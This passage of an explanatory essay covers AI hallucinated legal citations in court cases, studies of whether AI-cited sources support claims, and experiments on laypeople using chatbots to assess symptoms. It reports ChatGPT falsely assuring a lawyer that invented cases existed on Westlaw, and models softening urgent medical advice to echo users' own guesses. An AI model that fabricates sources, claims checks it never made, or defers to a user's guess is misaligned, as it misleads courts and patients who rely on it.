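Six of the decisions were invented. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges, but its docket number and law report citation belonged to other cases. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese but then discussed Anish Varghese, whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

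A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He followed the ordinary convention that a person who cites a source has read it, which failed here because Schwartz had relied on ChatGPT.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, though it's unclear whether he looked before filing the brief. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Garfinkel's students explained away random answers in much the same way. But Schwartz was defending himself against sanctions when he said this, and Castel found that he had deliberately avoided confirming what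 he had good reason to suspect.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases, and it gave the same assurance about the other cases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that the answers had misled him, but in a later one he said that he asked only after the judge had raised the possibility of sanctions, when he already suspected that the cases were fake. So the record doesn't establish that he relied on the answers.

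Like the reassurances ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks, these answers came from the same process as the claims they confirmed, with no independent check. A law librarian asked whether a case is real looks it up, and will rarely say yes if it isn't there. ChatGPT was only continuing the conversation, so it was likely to say yes whether or not the case existed, but the mention of Westlaw made it sound as if someone had looked there.

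Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to their client and each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's challenge.

The brief also cited some real cases, but Castel found that only one of them fully supported the point it was cited for, and another did so in part. Checking that each case existed would have exposed *Varghese* but would not have revealed this problem.

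### Later judgments and the case count

In a later English case about emergency housing, a barrister cited a decision called *El Gendi*. Dame Victoria Sharp explains in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that no such case exists. The citation number is real but belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates, so someone who checked only the number would have been reassured.

An earlier judge in the same claim had found five fictitious cases, which the solicitors called "cosmetic errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the judge couldn't establish whether AI was the cause. A fake citation is a strong reason to suspect that someone used a language model, but it isn't proof.

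Sharp's court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as LoDuca did. The court added that public criticism alone will rarely be a sufficient response to fake material. It still decided against contempt proceedings for the lawyers before it, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025).

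The barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his list of suspected and confirmed British cases reached 100 in October 2026. In November, a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) described a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a made-up case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search, so using a search engine doesn't guarantee that a source exists.

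Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the widest count, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

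The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI. It also depends on someone noticing the problem, a court discussing it and Charlotin finding the decision, which is easier in the United States because court records are more accessible there. In 2025 he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases. He now says there aren't that many, "all things considered". Both statements may be right, since even several thousand missed cases would be few compared with all the documents courts receive.

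The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He mainly credits better models and tools. But some recent decisions may not have reached him yet, and courts may be slower to notice a real case cited for a point it doesn't support than an invented one.

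### What sources do to readers

People outside the courts also treat a citation as a sign of where an answer came from. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), one participant said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source."

The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an answer to each from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

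| What Theta's answer included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

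The sources in this experiment were unusually helpful. The answers came from ChatGPT, but the researchers took the links from another service, Perplexity, and found that they were all real, relevant and generally accurate. The links could therefore contradict a wrong answer. Links to pages that don't exist or don't address the claim might only make a wrong answer more convincing. Even with these links, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people's average confidence in their own answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

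Most people (189 of 308) didn't click on any links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were still usually misled, but they got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from how careful they were.

Kim and colleagues point out that leaving out explanations has a drawback if the AI is usually right. According to the table, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong ones by 8.7. People would therefore do better with both sources and an explanation than with sources alone if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time (8.7 ÷ 15.2), and current chatbots are well above that on most questions.

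People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. One of Theta's answers put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. Although a contradiction was strong evidence against an answer, people still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers that had explanations.

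### Whether the cited page supports the claim

The researchers who wrote *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with links. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
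|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A quick look at the page is therefore of little use. If a reader opens a link from GPT-5.4 and sees that the page is on topic, the chance that it supports the claim rises only from 47.7% to about 51% (47.7 ÷ 93.7), assuming that every supporting page is on topic.

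The test was strict. The language model that judged the claims counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The test also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the link may have been meant only for the last one. Other tests have produced higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which the share of supported claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search.

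A model's citations can become less reliable when it searches more, even though a long search can seem like a sign of thoroughness, as it would be in a human researcher. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them.

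The AI summaries at the top of Google's search results have similar problems. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the summary included advice to keep the child awake that was not on any of the cited pages. Summaries with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

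Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well a summary's citations supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. A page that supports a claim can be wrong, and a model can cite the wrong page for a correct fact. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no clear link between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were, though six is too few to rule one out.

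### Duties, links and automatic checks

Courts mostly rely on filers' duty to verify their citations. A 2026 American court rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Such rules clarify who is responsible, but Schwartz and LoDuca already had a duty to make reasonable inquiries. Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves and may not have known the rules, although more than 800 cases involved lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

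Connecting a model to a legal database reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found that specialist legal research tools with this feature still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Automatic checks work well for catching invented cases. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers software that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it can't find. But Hicks, writing for the organization, says the tool can't determine whether a case supports the argument, and that this takes careful reading. Lawyers use a separate service, called a citator, to check whether a real case has been overturned.

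*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer's opponents pointed out invented quotations in his brief. He then admitted that he had used AI to revise it and had not checked the citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

Software can also compare a claim with the cited page. The program that Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with human reviewers on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the reviewers found support that the program had missed. Because most of its errors were false alarms, the program is useful for deciding what to read first.

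Readers without such software can ask the chatbot for the exact sentence in the source that supports its claim, then search the page for it. The search won't find an invented quotation. If the sentence does appear, the paragraph around it will usually show whether it supports the claim.

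## Members of the public using chatbots to assess symptoms

Patients don't have to know which of their symptoms matter, because a doctor will ask. Much of the diagnosis depends on those questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one.

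When a doctor stops asking questions and gives advice, the patient can usually assume the doctor has heard enough. A chatbot can give the same advice after a single incomplete message, and the advice may read just as well as if the message had been complete.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios each and asked them to imagine being the patient. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they considered relevant.

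Three groups each consulted a chatbot that ran on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition that any of the four had listed. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

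| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, that corresponds to roughly 47% of the control group. The control group and the chatbot users did not clearly differ in the level of care they chose, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. A New York Times report, reprinted as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), describes the chatbots as no better than Google, which is slightly generous given that the control group did better at naming conditions.

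The models' own choice of care was right only 56.3% of the time, so someone who made the same choice would often have been wrong. The result for conditions is more puzzling, because the models could nearly always give a good answer, but their users usually didn't reach one.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned, which shows roughly where the relevant ones disappeared.

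| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 90.8% to 99.2%, depending on the model |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share fell by about 26 points between the top two rows and by at least 34 points between the bottom two. So even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant named one at most about half the time. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to incomplete or inaccurate information from participants, but in these figures the larger drop came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions in the most conversations, but its users listed the fewest on average. The difference from Llama 3's users could be due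 to chance.

The top row may also make the loss from missing information look larger than it was. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" A model that answers only that question may never mention the right condition, even if the participant has described all the symptoms.

Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the lists, compared with the roughly 34% expected from picking among the chatbot's suggestions at random. If participants did choose from those suggestions, their keeping one was only weak evidence that it was relevant, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

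People ask chatbots about symptoms because they can't make the diagnosis themselves. When a chatbot offers two or three possibilities, users still have to choose between them, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis and requires knowledge they lack.

The researchers also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In a case reported by The Star, a user described severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The user hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

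The Star reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be the user's error. That figure seems to come from the 16 incomplete first messages, but an incomplete first message isn't the same as a user error. Nearly half of those users added something later, and a doctor would be unlikely to call it an error if a patient's opening sentence left something out.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the problem, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In another conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and also the Australian emergency number. A British user could see that those numbers were wrong, but few would know that a suggested diagnosis didn't fit their symptoms.

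### Two people with the same headache

Two participants with the scenario about the bleed around the brain described their symptoms to GPT-4o, in messages quoted by The Star. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache, and advised resting in a dark room and taking ordinary painkillers. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", had a stiff neck and couldn't stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

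Andrew Bean, the lead researcher, says that "very small words make very big differences". The words matter medically because a sudden, severe headache is a recognized warning sign of bleeding in the brain. A doctor who heard the calmer description would be expected to ask how the headache had started. GPT-4o didn't ask, and someone used to doctors could take that to mean that how it started didn't matter.

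But the missing word doesn't fully justify the model's advice, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, which GPT-4o mentioned only to the person with the sudden headache. Two conversations also don't show how much the wording contributed to the difference. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message sent twice might also have received different advice.

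People expect a professional to give similar advice to patients with similar symptoms, so a friend's account of what the doctor said can be useful. Relying on a chatbot's advice to a friend in this way is risky, and would be even if the chatbot's answers were consistent. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, reduced the randomness in a model's answers to Japanese descriptions of symptoms. The answers became more repeatable, but the model still recommended too little care in urgent cases.

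### How much of this is misreading

The clearest sign that participants applied human conventions is how they explained their choices. Two seem to have treated the chatbot much as they would a person, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confident wording is weak evidence of accuracy, as earlier sections showed. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) report that three older models, when asked to rate their confidence in answers about radiology reports, gave most of their most serious errors at least 8 out of 10. However, two people's explanations can't account for the results of a study with 1,298 participants.

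It's plausible that participants also took a lack of questions as a sign that the model had enough information, but Bean and colleagues didn't test this. Someone may leave out a symptom because they don't think it matters, find typing a nuisance, or have forgotten it, without concluding anything from the lack of questions. One participant seems to have been sensibly wary of the model rather than too trusting, and withheld information on purpose, apparently to test whether its suggestions fitted the symptoms they hadn't mentioned.

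The evidence is mixed on whether participants read the suggestions as a professional's shortlist. When a doctor names two possible conditions, the patient assumes that the doctor has considered others and ruled them out. About two-thirds of the models' suggestions were conditions that none of the four doctors had listed, so this assumption would have misled people. But participants' final answers contained about 40% fewer conditions than the models had suggested, which may mean that they didn't trust the models that much. However, participants were asked for conditions relevant to their decision, so someone who believed the whole list might have written down only the condition that worried them most.

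Misreading clearly didn't cause all of the loss. A reader who understands the model perfectly will still be misled if it suggests only wrong conditions, and one who drops a correct suggestion may be trusting the model too little. The experiment shows that information failed to pass in both directions between people and models, but it can't show how many of these failures came from expecting a chatbot to behave like a doctor.

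The illnesses were also made up. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told the newspaper that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A person in real pain knows where it hurts without looking it up in a written scenario, and has more reason to keep asking. They may also be frightened or too ill to type much. But the control group worked from the same scenarios, so the scenarios can't easily explain why that group did better at naming conditions.

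### Simulated patients do better than real people

Testing chatbots on people is slow, and researchers often use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three models in a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people.

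The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The scenarios in which simulated patients found it easy to name conditions weren't noticeably easier for people. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore get too high a score and wouldn't learn where real users run into trouble. Medical exam questions were no better a guide. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for a scenario on that topic gave a correct answer.

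Simulations can still show what a model is capable of when it does the questioning. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which works like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge each other. It starts a simulated case with limited information, then asks questions and orders tests before it settles on a diagnosis. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

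| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult published cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and internet search, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors were general practitioners and internists, and the report cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally give the most difficult cases to specialists or a team. The results are still impressive, and the system is clearly good at deciding what to ask next.

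However, neither of the losses in the Oxford experiment could occur in this test. The system requests information from a prepared case, so no patient can forget to mention that the headache was sudden. The system also names the diagnosis itself, so no layperson has to pick the right one from several suggestions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

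Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a small step beyond simulation. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Because doctors were watching, it couldn't show how patients would have fared acting on the chatbot's advice alone.

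### Newer models

The people in the Oxford experiment talked to the chatbots in 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times that the models behind ChatGPT had since become much better at health questions and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more often would help when users leave out information, but without the starting figure it is hard to tell how often the newer models ask.

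The 2024 chatbots asked too few questions. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, typed 222 short questions into four of them and had doctors judge the replies. The doctors found problems in 21.6% of the replies from Claude and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama, with the other two in between. One problem they looked for was failing to ask something essential, such as whether someone asking about period bleeding has already been through menopause.

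Hua and colleagues ran a similar test in July 2026 with models chosen to approximate the current ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

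In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies also asked questions. When the researchers sent the food-poisoning message to the ordinary ChatGPT app, it recommended sips of water and bland food, listed warning signs, and only then asked about other medical conditions. Someone who feels ill may stop reading after the advice about food and miss the warning signs and the question. When a person gives advice first, it usually means they have understood the problem, and a question they add at the end sounds like an afterthought.

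When the message was "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warning signs rather than home-care advice. So a model's tone may partly reflect how alarming the user's own words were. A patient who suggests food poisoning and gets advice on food poisoning may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis, when the advice mostly follows from the patient's own guess.

Other people's guesses can have the same effect. Hua and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions. In borderline cases, the advice was much more likely to change, mostly to something less urgent, if the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The evaluation also found that in more than half of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the system advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

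These tests suggest that newer models still often give advice before they know enough, but none of them repeats the Oxford comparison. The patients in Hua's study followed scripts or were played by a model, and each case ran only once for each model and set of instructions. A current model may make better suggestions and explain them more clearly, so its users could do much better than those in 2024, but they could also still drop the right suggestion half the time.

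### Making the chatbot ask first

Hua's study then added a short instruction with no medical facts about the four cases. It told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice, to say plainly if the patient was planning something unsafe, and to write a summary that the patient could read to a doctor or nurse. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered. But the instruction didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

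Breda and colleagues at Google tried the same idea on a much larger scale with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States described their symptoms to an AI called SymptomAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Some of the interviews followed the standard questions that doctors learn in training, while in others the model chose the questions.

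The researchers scored the lists using participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, checking whether that diagnosis was among SymptomAI's top five. The interview versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version. They included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. A newer model might gain less from an interview if it already asks more questions.

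Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than SymptomAI did. This isn't a fair comparison of a chatbot with a doctor's appointment, because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions. But it shows that the AI could make good use of what ordinary people told it, which the Oxford experiment had put in doubt.

However, the researchers scored SymptomAI's list, not what participants concluded from it. An interview can bring out symptoms that people would otherwise not mention, but a user who gets a list of five conditions still has to decide which to take seriously. The Oxford participants lost the most at that step. Asking users afterwards what they thought was wrong and what they planned to do would be a better test.

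Cotte and colleagues looked at patients' intentions before they used a tool built for assessing symptoms, and at the care they sought afterwards. According to Xi's (2026) summary for 2 Minute Medicine, patients were less uncertain after using the tool and made better use of health services. A general chatbot that answers whatever someone types may not have the same effect.

Anyone can tell an ordinary chatbot to ask its questions before offering advice, much as Hua and colleagues' instruction did. Their instruction also asked for a summary, which may be just as useful. Without the instruction, none of the 12 conversations in their main test contained a structured summary for a clinician, and with it 10 did. A patient who reads such a summary to a nurse on the phone no longer has to choose alone between the chatbot's suggestions, and the nurse can ask whatever the chatbot didn't.
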